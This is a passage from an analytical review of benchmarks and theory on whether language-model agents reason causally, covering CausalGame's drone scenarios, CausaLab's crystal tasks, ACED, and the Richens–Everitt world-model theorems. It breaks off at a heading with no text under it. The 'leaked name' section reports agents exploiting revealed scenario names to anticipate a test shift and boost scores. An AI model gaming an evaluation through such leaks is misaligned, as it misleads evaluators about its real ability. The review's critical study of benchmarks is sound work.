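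The benchmark's efficiency score is the easiest of its metrics for a trivial agent to do well on. It is the smallest sufficient number of interventions divided by the number the agent used, capped at 100%, so an agent that never intervenes scores 100%. Both language models scored 100% when they had tools for calculating correlations and testing independence, but they had mostly stopped intervening, and their directed F1 was lower than without the tools.

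Other researchers have addressed this problem by changing the baseline or the measure. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares each graph its program produces with a random graph that has the same number of arrows, so drawing too many or too few gives the program no advantage. *Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function* (Constantinou, 2019) showed that some common measures favour graphs with few links. The paper's own measure weights present and absent links by how often each occurs in the true graph.

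Deb and colleagues describe their results as an audit of the benchmark and don't claim to have settled what language models can do. Eight systems per level are too few for a fine ranking, and the team tested only two models, neither still the newest, with one prompt design each. The systems are also small and linear, and their link weights and noise let a program recover arrows by sorting variables by variance. The benchmark doesn't score that rule. The random player's score fell to 16.9% in a trial with sparser graphs, and the team plans to make the next version sparser.

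### Drones that survive for hidden reasons

An agent in *CausalGame* designs a drone and doesn't have to draw a graph. It gives each of seven components, such as the engine and the antenna, an armour value from 0 to 50. It can test designs by sending out 200 drones in up to ten batches. Then it commits to one design, and the game sends out 1,000 copies. The score is the share that survive, and in 13 of the 14 scenarios the agent needs 75% to win.

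Most scenarios begin with records of earlier flights, but only of drones that came back. This is selection bias. In six scenarios, a working antenna is dangerous because enemies can detect its signal, and in most of the six the biased records hide this. The game calculates the antenna's remaining health as

health = max(0, 50 − damage + min(3.5 × armour, 0.8 × damage))

Suppose a storm does 50 points of damage. It destroys an antenna without armour, and the chance of detection falls to 30% of its basic level. An antenna with an armour value of 10 keeps 35 points of health, which adds 0.75 × 35/50, or about 0.53, to the chance of detection. The records suggest the opposite, since drones with more antenna armour seem to survive better.

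Seven more scenarios have a hidden confounder. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from the university that led the work, traces the idea to William Farr, who noticed in the 1850s that fewer Londoners died of cholera on higher ground. Farr attributed the difference to altitude, but the cause was contaminated water lower down. In the game, drones at low altitude fail more often because of stronger electromagnetic interference, which the early data don't show. The last scenario adds measurement error that gets worse in bad weather.

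### Four simple players

| Player | What it does | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Submits the initial design | 49.0% |
| Random | Picks each armour value at random from 0 to 50 | 52.0% |
| Uniform high | Sets every armour value to 50 | 52.7% |
| Random deployment with analysis | Sends out ten random designs, then a language model studies the results and submits a design | 57.5% |
| Average of 30 agents | Chooses its own experiments and design | 62.1% |
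| Best agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | Chooses its own experiments and design | 68.0% |
| Calculated optimum | Uses the true equations | 78–85% |

Two of the 30 agents, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did worse than the player that sets all armour to 50. (The 68.0% is for agents that act over many turns. When models had to do everything in a single turn by writing code, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 68.6%.)

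The averages don't show that a fixed rule is enough in some scenarios. In four of the seven interference scenarios, setting all armour to 50 wins every time, with about 78% survival. The game's equations suggest that the rule works because it blocks most of the interference, even though it doesn't take interference into account. These scenarios add a shield, and each point of shield armour blocks 1.5% of the interference, so 50 points block 75%. The best design blocks 92.5%, with 25 points of armour and a signal filter. Six interference scenarios, including the four that the rule wins, keep their conditions the same throughout. Only two of the 30 agents' 180 average scores in those six scenarios reach 78%.

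The agents' best average score, 77.5%, came in an antenna scenario that the default design always wins. That scenario starts from a nearly optimal design, so a high score there is little evidence of discovery. *CausalGame* attributes such wins to the small margin between the threshold and the optimum, and relies on the graded explanations to distinguish them from wins that reflect understanding. Reporting the fixed rules' scores beside the agents' for every scenario would also have helped.

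Random deployment with analysis is the most informative of the four baselines because it removes only the agent's choice of experiments. The average agent scored 4.6 points more than this baseline. The figures don't establish the conclusion in MBZUAI's article that interaction without causal reasoning adds almost no value. A proper test would compare each model's score when it chooses its own experiments with its score on random ones, but the paper gives only the average and a range of 52–63% for scores on random experiments.

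### How far the agents are from the optimum

The calculated optimum is not a reliable upper limit on survival. It is about 82% for the antenna scenarios, but 926 of 1,000 drones survived in a session of the standard version shown on the *CausalGame* project page. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The calculation may have varied only the antenna's armour.

Two scenarios put the optimum out of reach in a different way, by changing conditions between the experiments and the final test. In the weather scenario, storms hit 70% of flights during the experiments but only 30% in the final test, which reverses the best choice of antenna armour. The prompts printed in the paper contain no warning of this change, so even an ideal observer would choose the design that suited the earlier weather. Only an oracle could reliably reach the optimum.

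The agents averaged 25.3% in the weather scenario and 32.7% in the other. These two scenarios account for more than half of the best agent's distance from the optimum. In the remaining twelve scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 74.4%, against an optimum of about 81%.

### Keeping the best design so far

An agent that scores between the rules and the optimum may only be using trial and error. It could try ten designs and submit the one with the highest survival. This rule would be interventional but wouldn't require any understanding of why a design works. The paper doesn't score it.

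Small batches would limit how well it does. Suppose all ten designs have a true survival rate of 60% and each batch has 20 drones. The luckiest batch will show about 76% survival on average, making its design look better than the others. In the final test on 1,000 drones, that design's survival rate will fall back to about 60%.

Many sessions fit this picture. Among agents that saw 75–85% survival in their experiments, those that earned full marks for causal reasoning gained an average of 3.0 points in the final test, while the rest lost an average of 4.5. *CausalGame* takes this to mean that causal reasoning protects an agent from trusting lucky results. Alternatively, agents that understood the antenna may have submitted designs whose true survival rate was already above 80%, so luck had inflated their experimental results less.

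An agent's choices alone are often not enough to tell whether it reasons causally or follows a fixed rule. In one successful session, GPT-OSS-120B raised the antenna's armour to 20, and 6 of 10 drones survived. With armour of 0, 17 of 20 survived. The model explained the signal correctly and submitted a design with armour of 0, but a player that kept its best design without explaining anything would have submitted the same one.

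Other sessions look worse than trial and error. In 9.7% of 504 antenna sessions, the agent tried an armour value in the best range, 5 or less, and then submitted 10 or more. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 got 70% survival at 5 but still submitted 10. The researchers also count it as a failure that in 74.4% of sessions the agent tried only one or two values for some component. That is less convincing, since experimenters ordinarily hold most components fixed while changing one.

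Changes to the records give the clearest sign that agents relied on misleading correlations. Removing the selection bias raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%, though even a careful reasoner might improve with complete records because they are more informative. Survival also rose by about four points in both the antenna and the interference scenarios when the agents got no records at all, and an agent that recognised the bias would have no reason to do better with less information.

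### How the explanations were graded

Each agent also writes a report, which three language models grade on a 16-point scale. They receive the true mechanism, the facts of the session and the agent's account, and for each criterion they award full, half or no marks:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies the true causal mechanism | 5 |
| Recognises the misleading correlation | 4 |
| Explains at least two causal steps and proposes a test | 2 |
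| Supports its conclusions with specific results | 2 |
| Admits specific errors or uncertainties | 2 |
| Connects data to conclusions | 1 |

On each of the first three criteria, which make up the causal reasoning score, 5–7% of sessions earned full marks and 87–92% earned nothing. In the antenna scenarios, the average score for naming the mechanism rose from 0.05 out of 1 in the group with the lowest survival to 0.42 in the group with the highest. In the interference scenarios, only two sessions came close to the optimum, and neither earned any credit for causal reasoning.

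The grading probably underestimates some agents. In one of the three sessions whose grades the paper prints, the judge gave no marks for the mechanism or the misleading correlation, writing that it had received no description of either. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. An agent that worked out the mechanism but left it out of its report would also earn nothing. A low grade is therefore weaker evidence that an agent lacks understanding than a design that ignores the agent's own results.

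### A leaked name and the latest models

Some agents found a shortcut that none of the simple players covered. The game's software revealed each scenario's internal name, and one agent learned from the name that the environment would shift before the final test. Thirteen models repeated such names in 20–62% of their reports. Knowing the name raised survival by 18.5 points on average in those trials, nearly as much as the best agent's lead over the default design. The researchers fixed the leak before collecting the paper's main results.

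Published figures for CausalGame differ. The paper tests 30 agents, but the *CausalGame* conference abstract gives 29. The *Leaderboard* also lists 29, leaving out GLM-5.2. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro first with 70.9%, but the paper gives that model 64.6%. The leaderboard may predate the final runs. Its newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it has no scores for the stronger models released since. Neither benchmark therefore shows how current agents compare with the simple players.

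## CausaLab: accurate predictions from wrong causal graphs

CausalGame's graders had to judge causal knowledge from free-text reports. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) has the agent write a causal graph and an equation in a fixed format at every step, so that a program can compare them with the true ones. The agent also has to predict a number. The best model often predicted it correctly while stating fewer than a third of the arrows in the true graph. Ordinary regression could probably have done the same, but the paper doesn't include it as a baseline.

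### Crystals with a hidden frequency

Each episode takes place in a simulated laboratory with crystals that have a resonance frequency and properties such as temperature and conductivity. A hidden causal graph links three to seven of these variables. Each variable equals a base value plus the weighted sum of its causes (a harder version adds their squares), normally with no noise. Within an episode, the properties' base values differ between crystals, but the graph, the weights and the frequency's base value are the same for all of them.

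The agent starts with records of earlier crystals, two in the main tests. It can then adjust one property at a time on a laboratory crystal, up to 20 times when there are six variables. An adjustment changes the property's base value, but the property's causes still affect it, unlike in an intervention that cuts off their influence. Finally, the agent has to predict another crystal's frequency from all of that crystal's other properties.

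GPT-5.2-high got these results on graphs with six variables:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Stated arrows that were right | True arrows stated | Directed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 records | 90% | 99% | 32% | 0.47 |
| 20 records | 92% | 100% | 32% | 0.47 |
| 5 records, up to 20 adjustments | 80% | 89% | 78% | 0.80 |

Adjustments greatly improved the graph but not the predictions. If each setting had 50 episodes, the drop from 90% to 80% is a difference of only five episodes, so it could be due to chance.

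### Predicting without the arrows

The test crystal displays everything that its frequency depends on, so a player can predict the frequency without knowing how the other properties affect each other. Suppose there are three variables, and the hidden equation is

frequency = 10 + 2 × temperature + 3 × conductivity

A player has three records:

| Crystal | Temperature | Conductivity | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
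| First | 20 | 20 | 110 |
| Second | 30 | 20 | 130 |
| Third | 30 | 40 | 190 |
| Test crystal | 40 | 30 | ? |

The first two crystals differ only in temperature, and a difference of 10 in temperature goes with a difference of 20 in frequency, so the weight for temperature is 2. The second and third differ only in conductivity, which gives conductivity a weight of 60/20 = 3. The base value is 110 − 40 − 60 = 10. The player predicts a frequency of 10 + 80 + 90 = 180 for the test crystal, which is correct.

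These records fit both a graph in which each one-unit rise in temperature raises conductivity by half a unit and a graph in which conductivity has the same effect on temperature. The direction would matter if someone adjusted the test crystal. Raising the temperature's base value by 10 adds 20 to the frequency directly. If temperature also affects conductivity, conductivity rises by 5 and adds another 15, for a total of 35. CausaLab never requires a prediction about the effect of such an adjustment on the test crystal.

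With six variables, the frequency equation has a base value and at most five weights to determine. Because there is no noise, six sufficiently varied measurements determine them all, so ten or twenty records are plenty. Five records are one too few, but the agent can also measure the laboratory crystal. Each adjustment to the crystal gives another measurement that obeys the same equation, so regression can use those too.

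Yang and colleagues report no regression baseline, and the description of CausaLab's code lists only language-model agents. Judging by the design, regression should predict nearly every frequency in the linear version once it has enough varied measurements. If it does, GPT-5.2-high's 92% is not evidence of causal knowledge. If regression often fails, perhaps because the records are too similar, the model must have used something other than regression.

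The baseline would also help interpret weak scores. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on six-variable graphs fell from 30% with five records to 14% with twenty, although extra records can only help regression. The model seems to have trouble solving equations. The prompt tells agents to derive the frequency equation by causal reasoning and not by fitting curves, but an agent that has only records can do little except fit curves. CausaLab's project page, *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*, itself states that "correlations are enough to extrapolate a number".

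### Missing arrows

Regression could also produce the low graph score. In the main tests, the frequency affects no other variable, so any property with a weight in the frequency's equation must be a cause. A player could draw arrows only from these properties to the frequency. Those arrows would be right, but all the arrows between properties would be missing.

GPT-5.2-high's results fit this pattern. With 20 records, it scored a perfect 1.00 for the arrows into the frequency and for their weights. It stated 31.6% of all true arrows whether it had 5, 10 or 20 records. If every stated arrow is right, this gives

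F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.316 / (1 + 0.316) ≈ 0.48

which nearly matches the reported average of 0.47. So although the project page describes the recovered graph as "simply wrong", it was incomplete. Leaving out arrows whose direction was unclear may even have been sensible, since the format has no way to state an undirected link. Nor is 0.47 far above what guessing can earn on graphs this dense: linking every pair in a random order would score about 0.37.

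The score of 0.80 with adjustments is much better evidence of causal discovery, because regression on the frequency alone cannot find arrows between the other properties. There is still no estimate of the best achievable score to compare it with. A program could provide one by adjusting each property, noting which others change, putting the properties in causal order and solving for the weights. Without noise, 20 adjustments should be enough to recover nearly the whole graph.

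### Disturbances and ready-made experiments

Yang and colleagues also added hidden disturbances to four-variable systems. When the disturbances affected only properties other than the frequency, GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed between 40% and 54%, compared with 48% without them, while its directed F1 fell from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70. A regression player would also keep its accuracy, because the disturbed properties are visible and the frequency equation still holds exactly. When the disturbances could affect the frequency, accuracy fell to between 26% and 40%.

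A quadratic version showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5-mini's accuracy halved to 24%, while its directed F1 fell only to 0.74, so it could still find most of the arrows in the causal graph but not the numbers that go with them.

In another test, GPT-5-mini received a ready-made series of adjustments, chosen to leave few possible graphs, in place of running its own:

| Graph size | Accuracy, own adjustments | Accuracy, ready-made | Directed F1, own adjustments | Directed F1, ready-made |
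|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variables | 48% | 90% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 6 variables | 24% | 44% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that recorded experiments cannot replace the agent's own choice of experiments. The gain in accuracy is what we would expect from giving a regression better data. The drops in F1 are small for 50 graphs with one run each, and they may occur because an agent that experiments has to restate its graph after each result, while an agent with a complete record can solve for the frequency and go straight to the answer. Like the agent in Alchemy, the agent with the record may have had evidence that it didn't use. Requiring a full graph before the prediction would help separate these explanations.

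### Stopping with half the budget left

GPT-5-mini left about half its adjustments unused, whether or not it succeeded. Yang and colleagues see this as premature commitment, but half the adjustments are enough to predict the frequency. When there are four variables, six adjustments plus two records give eight measurements for at most four unknowns.

According to CausaLab's project page, the final hypothesis matched the data the agent already had 90.8% of the time in successful runs, but only 45.6% of the time in failed runs. Adding a step where the agent checked its hypothesis against its data raised accuracy on four-variable graphs from 48% to 60%. Over 50 episodes, that is a gain of six successes, which could be due to chance. A regression passes such a check automatically if its equation has the right form, so passing is little evidence that the arrows between the other properties are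 correct.

### Whether the graph drives the prediction

An agent may write down a graph that plays no part in its prediction.

Some of CausaLab's figures raise this possibility. GPT-5.2-high predicted every frequency correctly on four-variable graphs with no records and three or six adjustments, yet its stated weights scored only about 0.34. Mostly wrong equations could hardly give the right number every time, so either the model calculated with an equation it didn't state, or the scoring missed many of its hypotheses. The second explanation is plausible because precision and recall were both close to a third, as they would be if the scoring had a nearly perfect graph for a third of the episodes and none for the rest.

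*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) closes this gap by using the agent's stated law to make the predictions. The agent sees data from a world with slightly altered physics and reports an equation, which a program uses to predict new motion. In six of 20 trials, the equation predicted well despite having the wrong form, and in three it predicted badly despite having the right form. One agent's analysis suggested that drag grew with speed to the power of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. The agent reported linear drag because it was simpler, and its equation still passed. These proportions are provisional because only 22 of the 60 planned trials had produced graded results.

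CausaLab could calculate the frequency from the agent's stated equation in the same way. That would test the equation but not the arrows between other properties.

Researchers can also check whether a model has learned a mechanism without asking it to describe one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a network predicted planetary orbits accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output the forces on the planets, those forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed with the data.

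### Knowledge that an agent reports badly

Giving a poor account of something doesn't prove ignorance of it either. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, describes experiments in which people judge whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar, typically without being able to state its rules. In one experiment, people who said they were guessing were right 65% of the time, significantly above chance.

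*MIRAGE* (2024) found a similar gap in language models, which were almost always worse at stating a rule than at applying it to a new example. It concluded that most of their correct answers didn't depend on finding the rule, but the models may have had a usable rule that they described badly. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) scored both abilities in a text adventure. People beat the strongest model by 13% at acting on hidden rules and by 30% at stating them.

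*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its explanations by the same process as its answers, with no access to how it reached those answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations are still informative. They showed five other models one model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to predict its answer about a similar patient. The predictors made 11–37% fewer errors when they also saw the model's explanation. However, 5–15% of explanations misled all five predictors, so a single explanation is weak evidence.

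The same test would work on a causal graph. In the crystal example, an agent whose stated graph includes an arrow from temperature to conductivity should predict that the temperature adjustment will raise the frequency by 35, while an agent whose graph omits the arrow should predict a rise of 20. If the agents' predictions don't follow their stated graphs, they are producing them some other way.

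### A fix, an account and a simple script

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) scores agents' actions separately from their causal accounts and also runs simple baselines. Each agent has 15 experiments to repair a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse. A fix passes if it recovers at least 90% of the best available improvement. The agent must also identify the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlates, and the direction in which each useful control works.

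A script that ranked controls by their correlation with the output, then tested them, fixed 51% of 54 systems. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fixed 53%. These similar fix rates give little reason to think the agent did more than shortlist controls and test them, although the script had the advantage of keeping all its data, while the agents relied mainly on their own notes.

The accounts distinguish the script from GPT-6 Astra better. The script's accounts were poor, whereas GPT-6 Astra produced both a working fix and an adequate account in 43% of systems. Across all 12 models, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct account. Some failures came from lost evidence. When GPT-6 Astra could see its full history, it passed both tests in 56% of systems, up from 41% in its first run.

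## When success across changed tasks implies a causal model

If GPT-6 Astra had fixed far more of ACED's systems than the correlational script did, a critic could still have proposed a better script. Nobody can list every simple rule, and some shortcuts surprise the people who built the test, as the leaked scenario names in CausalGame did. Dasgupta and colleagues could exclude every rule based on conditioning because they could calculate the best one. Nobody knows how to calculate the best rule that doesn't use a causal graph, so comparing scores can't exclude that whole class.

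A lookup table, one member of the class, can match any score. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could keep up a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The philosopher Ned Block later used such a machine to argue that intelligence depends on how a system works inside. The same argument applies to causal tests. If an agent sees ten results, each on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and a table with 1,024 lines can hold the best answer to each. Fifty results would take more than 10¹⁵ lines, but the table needs only the lines for histories that occur in the test.

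A lookup table is an unlikely explanation for a real agent that succeeds on held-out causal structures, because something would have had to fill in the right answers for graphs that never occurred in training. But a table could still produce the same scores, so no finite set of scores proves that an agent uses a causal model. Researchers have therefore tried to prove what an agent's choices must contain if it does well under enough changes, and they have looked inside trained networks.

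### A theorem about robust agents

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an environment whose variables form a causal graph. The agent sees some or none of the variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and some of the variables, but the decision doesn't affect the variables. This setup covers classifying images but not steering a robot. Their theorem also assumes that no single policy is best in every possible environment, since an agent with such a policy would have nothing to learn.

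The environment then undergoes a shift, which the theorem defines as an intervention that changes a variable without reference to any other variable, for example by fixing its value, adding 2 to it or swapping yes and no. A shift can also be a random choice among such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who must make good decisions there without experimenting on them.

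Regret measures how far the agent falls short:

regret = average payoff of the best policy − average payoff of the agent's policy

If the agent has no regret under any shift, its choices determine the causal graph of everything that affects the payoff and all the probabilities in that graph. If its regret is always at most a small δ, its choices determine an approximate graph. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse for the approximate case: an agent with a nearly correct causal model can keep its regret low.

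The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but not its average.

### Reading a graph from bets

A two-variable example shows how an agent's choices reveal a causal graph. X and Y are each 0 or 1. The agent sees neither, bets on the value of Y, and earns 1 point if it is right. With probability q, the experimenter sets X to 1 and leaves Y alone. Otherwise, the experimenter sets Y to 0. The agent knows this rule and the value of q, but not which of the two happened.

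Let p be the chance that Y is 1 when somebody sets X to 1. The average payoffs are:

bet on 1: qp  
bet on 0: q(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 1 − qp

The two are equal when q = 1/(2p). An agent with no regret therefore bets on 0 when q is below this value and on 1 when it is above. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, p must be 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. When p is below one half, the experimenter can set Y to 1 in the other branch of the lottery and find the chance of a 0 in the same way.

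Now compare two worlds that look identical to an observer. In both, X is 1 half the time, and Y is 1 in 80% of the cases where X is 1 and in 40% of the others. In one world X causes Y, and in the other Y causes X. An agent with no regret would bet as follows:

| World | Experimenter sets X to | Bet if q = 1 | Switches at q = | Implied chance that Y is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 80% |
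| X → Y | 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 40% |
| Y → X | 1 | 1 | 0.833 | 60% |
| Y → X | 0 | 1 | 0.833 | 60% |

The chance implied by the agent's bets depends on X in the first world but not in the second, so there must be an arrow from X to Y in the first and none in the second. An observer can tell the worlds apart from the bets alone, without thinking of any rival rules. An agent that conditioned on X would bet in the second world as if it were in the first, and would lose points. To do well in both, it needs interventions or other information that distinguishes them.

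Because the payoff depends only on Y, these bets do not show whether Y affects X. The payoff in Richens and Everitt's own example depends on both variables, so they can test both directions. In larger graphs, they start with the variables that directly affect the payoff and work backwards. They find a variable's direct causes using interventions that fix all the others.

### Averages hide a missing arrow

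The theorem concerns the largest regret under any shift, whereas the tests in the earlier cases mostly report averages. In the first world, an agent that ignores X and always assumes a 60% chance that Y is 1 never loses more than a third of a point on the lotteries above, so a regret limit of one third could not reveal the missing arrow from X to Y. If the experimenter draws q uniformly from 0 to 1 and sets X to 0 or 1 equally often, with Y set to 0 in the other branch, the agent earns about 95% of the maximum despite ignoring the effect of X on Y.

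No finite test satisfies the theorem's conditions exactly, because the agent has to do well under every lottery over interventions on every variable, including variables it cannot see. Dasgupta and colleagues' final step always set one variable to −5, and Lampinen and colleagues' held-out link was one change to the structure. Their agents' success is evidence of robustness only to those changes. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts must still have some causal knowledge, but less than the full graph.

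The theorem also excludes tasks in which the decision changes the environment, such as mixing potions in Alchemy or running tests on a blicket detector. Richens and Everitt think this restriction mainly simplifies the proof. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to such tasks.

### Agents with long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The agent always sees which of a finite number of states the environment is in, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose that for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.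 Its choices then determine the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has a probability of 50%, an observer who estimates that probability from the behavior of an agent that is perfect on goals of up to 5 steps can be off by up to 0.35. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one, but on goals of up to 201 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. An observer can therefore learn more from an agent's performance on long goals than from a high success rate on short ones.

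The proof again uses forced choices, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a version that is easy to follow. The agent will attempt the same action ten times. Before it starts, it has to commit to ending up with either "at most k" successes or "more than k". If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A good agent therefore commits to "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2 and to "at most k" from 3 upwards. Nayebi's formula turns this into an estimate:

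P ≈ (number of times the agent chose "more than k" − ½) / n = 2.5 / 10 = 0.25

More attempts give a finer estimate. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals reveal nothing useful about these probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best for the next step, not how likely that action is to succeed.

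In a simulation, Richens and colleagues extracted models from agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A "world model" in this sense lists the probable results of each action in each state. This is close to what an interventional rule stores, and it need not include arrows between variables. Nayebi points out that such a list doesn't generally determine the causal relations between parts of a state that occur at the same time. The 2024 theorem yields a graph because its shifts can hold any combination of variables fixed, which makes it possible to tell direct causes from indirect ones.

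### Objections and extensions from 2026

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no imperfect agent can meet the 2025 theorem's condition at every goal length. They prove this for agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. Suppose an agent loses 1% of its chance of success each time a goal takes it through a weak spot. If a goal takes it through that spot 500 times, its chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of the best agent's, or less than 1%. The agent may still be excellent at everything that avoids the spot.

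Their remedy is to certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. If the agent meets the condition on these goals, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

for any δ below one half. With P = 0.5, n = 20 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.04, while the 2025 formula gives 0.17. Outside the certified transitions, Lu and colleagues show that a model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the true one. Their method also takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it. It can therefore test an agent in a simulation whose rules the tester knows, but it can't use the agent to find out how an unknown environment works.

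Nayebi replaces the condition on every goal with one on average regret, which is closer to what benchmarks measure, and allows agents that choose partly at random. The average has to cover a set of diagnostic goals like the one with ten attempts, so an ordinary benchmark average doesn't qualify. For agents that see only part of their environment, Nayebi proves a weaker result: the agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions, but its choices needn't reveal the hidden workings behind them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the 2025 result to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment.

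According to Nayebi, even perfect knowledge of what each action would do leaves counterfactual questions open, because it doesn't show how the noise under one action relates to the noise under another. More generally, no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. In CausaLab's main task, for example, an agent can predict the frequency without modeling any arrows between the other properties.

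### Would a table have learned a model?

Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who could query the agent under every shift could work out the causal graph. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses, so a table listing the best bet for every lottery would also meet the theorem's conditions. The same procedure would recover the same graph from the table.

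So the theorem doesn't refute the table argument, but it implies that a table complete enough to pass every test would have the causal graph spread across its lines. Whether that counts as having learned a causal model depends on what someone wants to know. The difference between using a table and calculating with a graph doesn't matter for predicting the agent's choices under the same shifts and payoff, but it does matter if the payoff changes. An agent that calculates with a graph can work out the best decision for the new payoff, while the table has no line for it, even though an outsider could extract the graph from the table and do the calculation. Changing the payoff without further training would therefore be a useful test, but a critic can always imagine a table with more lines, so finding out how the agent works requires examining its internals.

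### Comparing internal states with the optimum

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents, both in their behaviour and in the contents of their memory, and found almost no difference in behaviour. The 14 tasks were ten prediction problems and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough for the researchers to calculate the optimum, and none involved a causal graph.

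In one task, a player predicts the tosses of a biased coin. An ideal player needs to remember only how many heads and tails have come up, not their order. If every bias was equally likely at the start, then after two heads and a tail the player gives the next toss a (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60% probability of heads.

The researchers fed both players the same history and trained a smaller network to translate one player's memory into the other's. They checked whether the translated memory matched the real one and led to the same output. If the translation works in both directions, each player can simulate the other, and the researchers count their computations as equivalent.

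Translating the trained network's states into the ideal player's states worked well. The reverse sometimes failed, probably because the network stored more information than it needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the ideal player in the same state, but may leave the network in two different states because training didn't reward it for discarding the order. A translation then can't determine from the ideal player's state which of the two states the network is in.

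The researchers also ran this comparison on untrained networks as a baseline, and the memories often matched about as well as they did after training. They suspect that a large random network's memory ends up different for every input history, so a translator can recover almost anything from it. Matching memories are therefore weak evidence unless the outputs also agree after translation.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on six kinds of task. Ordinary meta-trained agents could reach the optimal policy with memories that differed from the ideal player's. Agents that also learned to predict their next observations and rewards had memories closer to the ideal player's, even on tasks where both kinds of agent behaved optimally.

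The difference had practical effects. In one task, one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the rest give 1. An eleventh arm gives at most 1, but its reward identifies the best arm (0.3 means the third). A good player gives up a little reward to try the eleventh arm first. Ordinary agents struggled with such tasks, and the agents with better memories also generalised better. Two agents with equal scores can therefore differ internally in ways that affect their performance when the task changes.

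### Editing a network's causal model

A translator or decoder shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in networks that count objects in images, the information that can be decoded does not always match the information the network uses. To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations (the numbers passing through it) and check whether the output changes as expected.

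Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, did this with causal graphs. They built 59,049 linear systems of four variables and gave each a four-letter name. A small transformer learned to predict text about these systems in an invented language. Some lines reported noisy results of interventions. Others answered counterfactual questions, such as what the values would have been if V1 had been −2, given that V2 was in fact −0.3. For 1,000 of the systems, the transformer saw only the intervention results.

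It could nevertheless answer questions about those 1,000 systems, with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the same average answer. This rules out memorised answers, but the baseline is very weak. A fairer baseline would look up the average result of each recorded intervention, although it would ignore the observed value, which the correct answer depends on.

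Next, the researchers trained linear decoders to predict each system's ten weights (six for links and four for constants) from the transformer's activations, and tested them on systems not used in training. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, so guessing is right 33% of the time. Accuracy was near that level in the first layer and rose in later layers. At the best layer for each weight, the decoders predicted one constant perfectly and the other nine weights with 50–77% accuracy. The transformer's answers were almost perfect, so it must have had information about the weights that these decoders did not recover.

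The researchers then edited the activations until the decoder output a link weight of 1 instead of 0. In their example, the transformer's answers became correct for a system with the extra link. This is much better evidence than decoding, because one edit changed the answers as a change in the graph would, and a separate rule for each question would not obviously produce that pattern. But one example can't show how reliably such edits work, and this edit was in the third layer, where the decoder for that weight was right only 40% of the time.

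### When inspection finds a collection of rules

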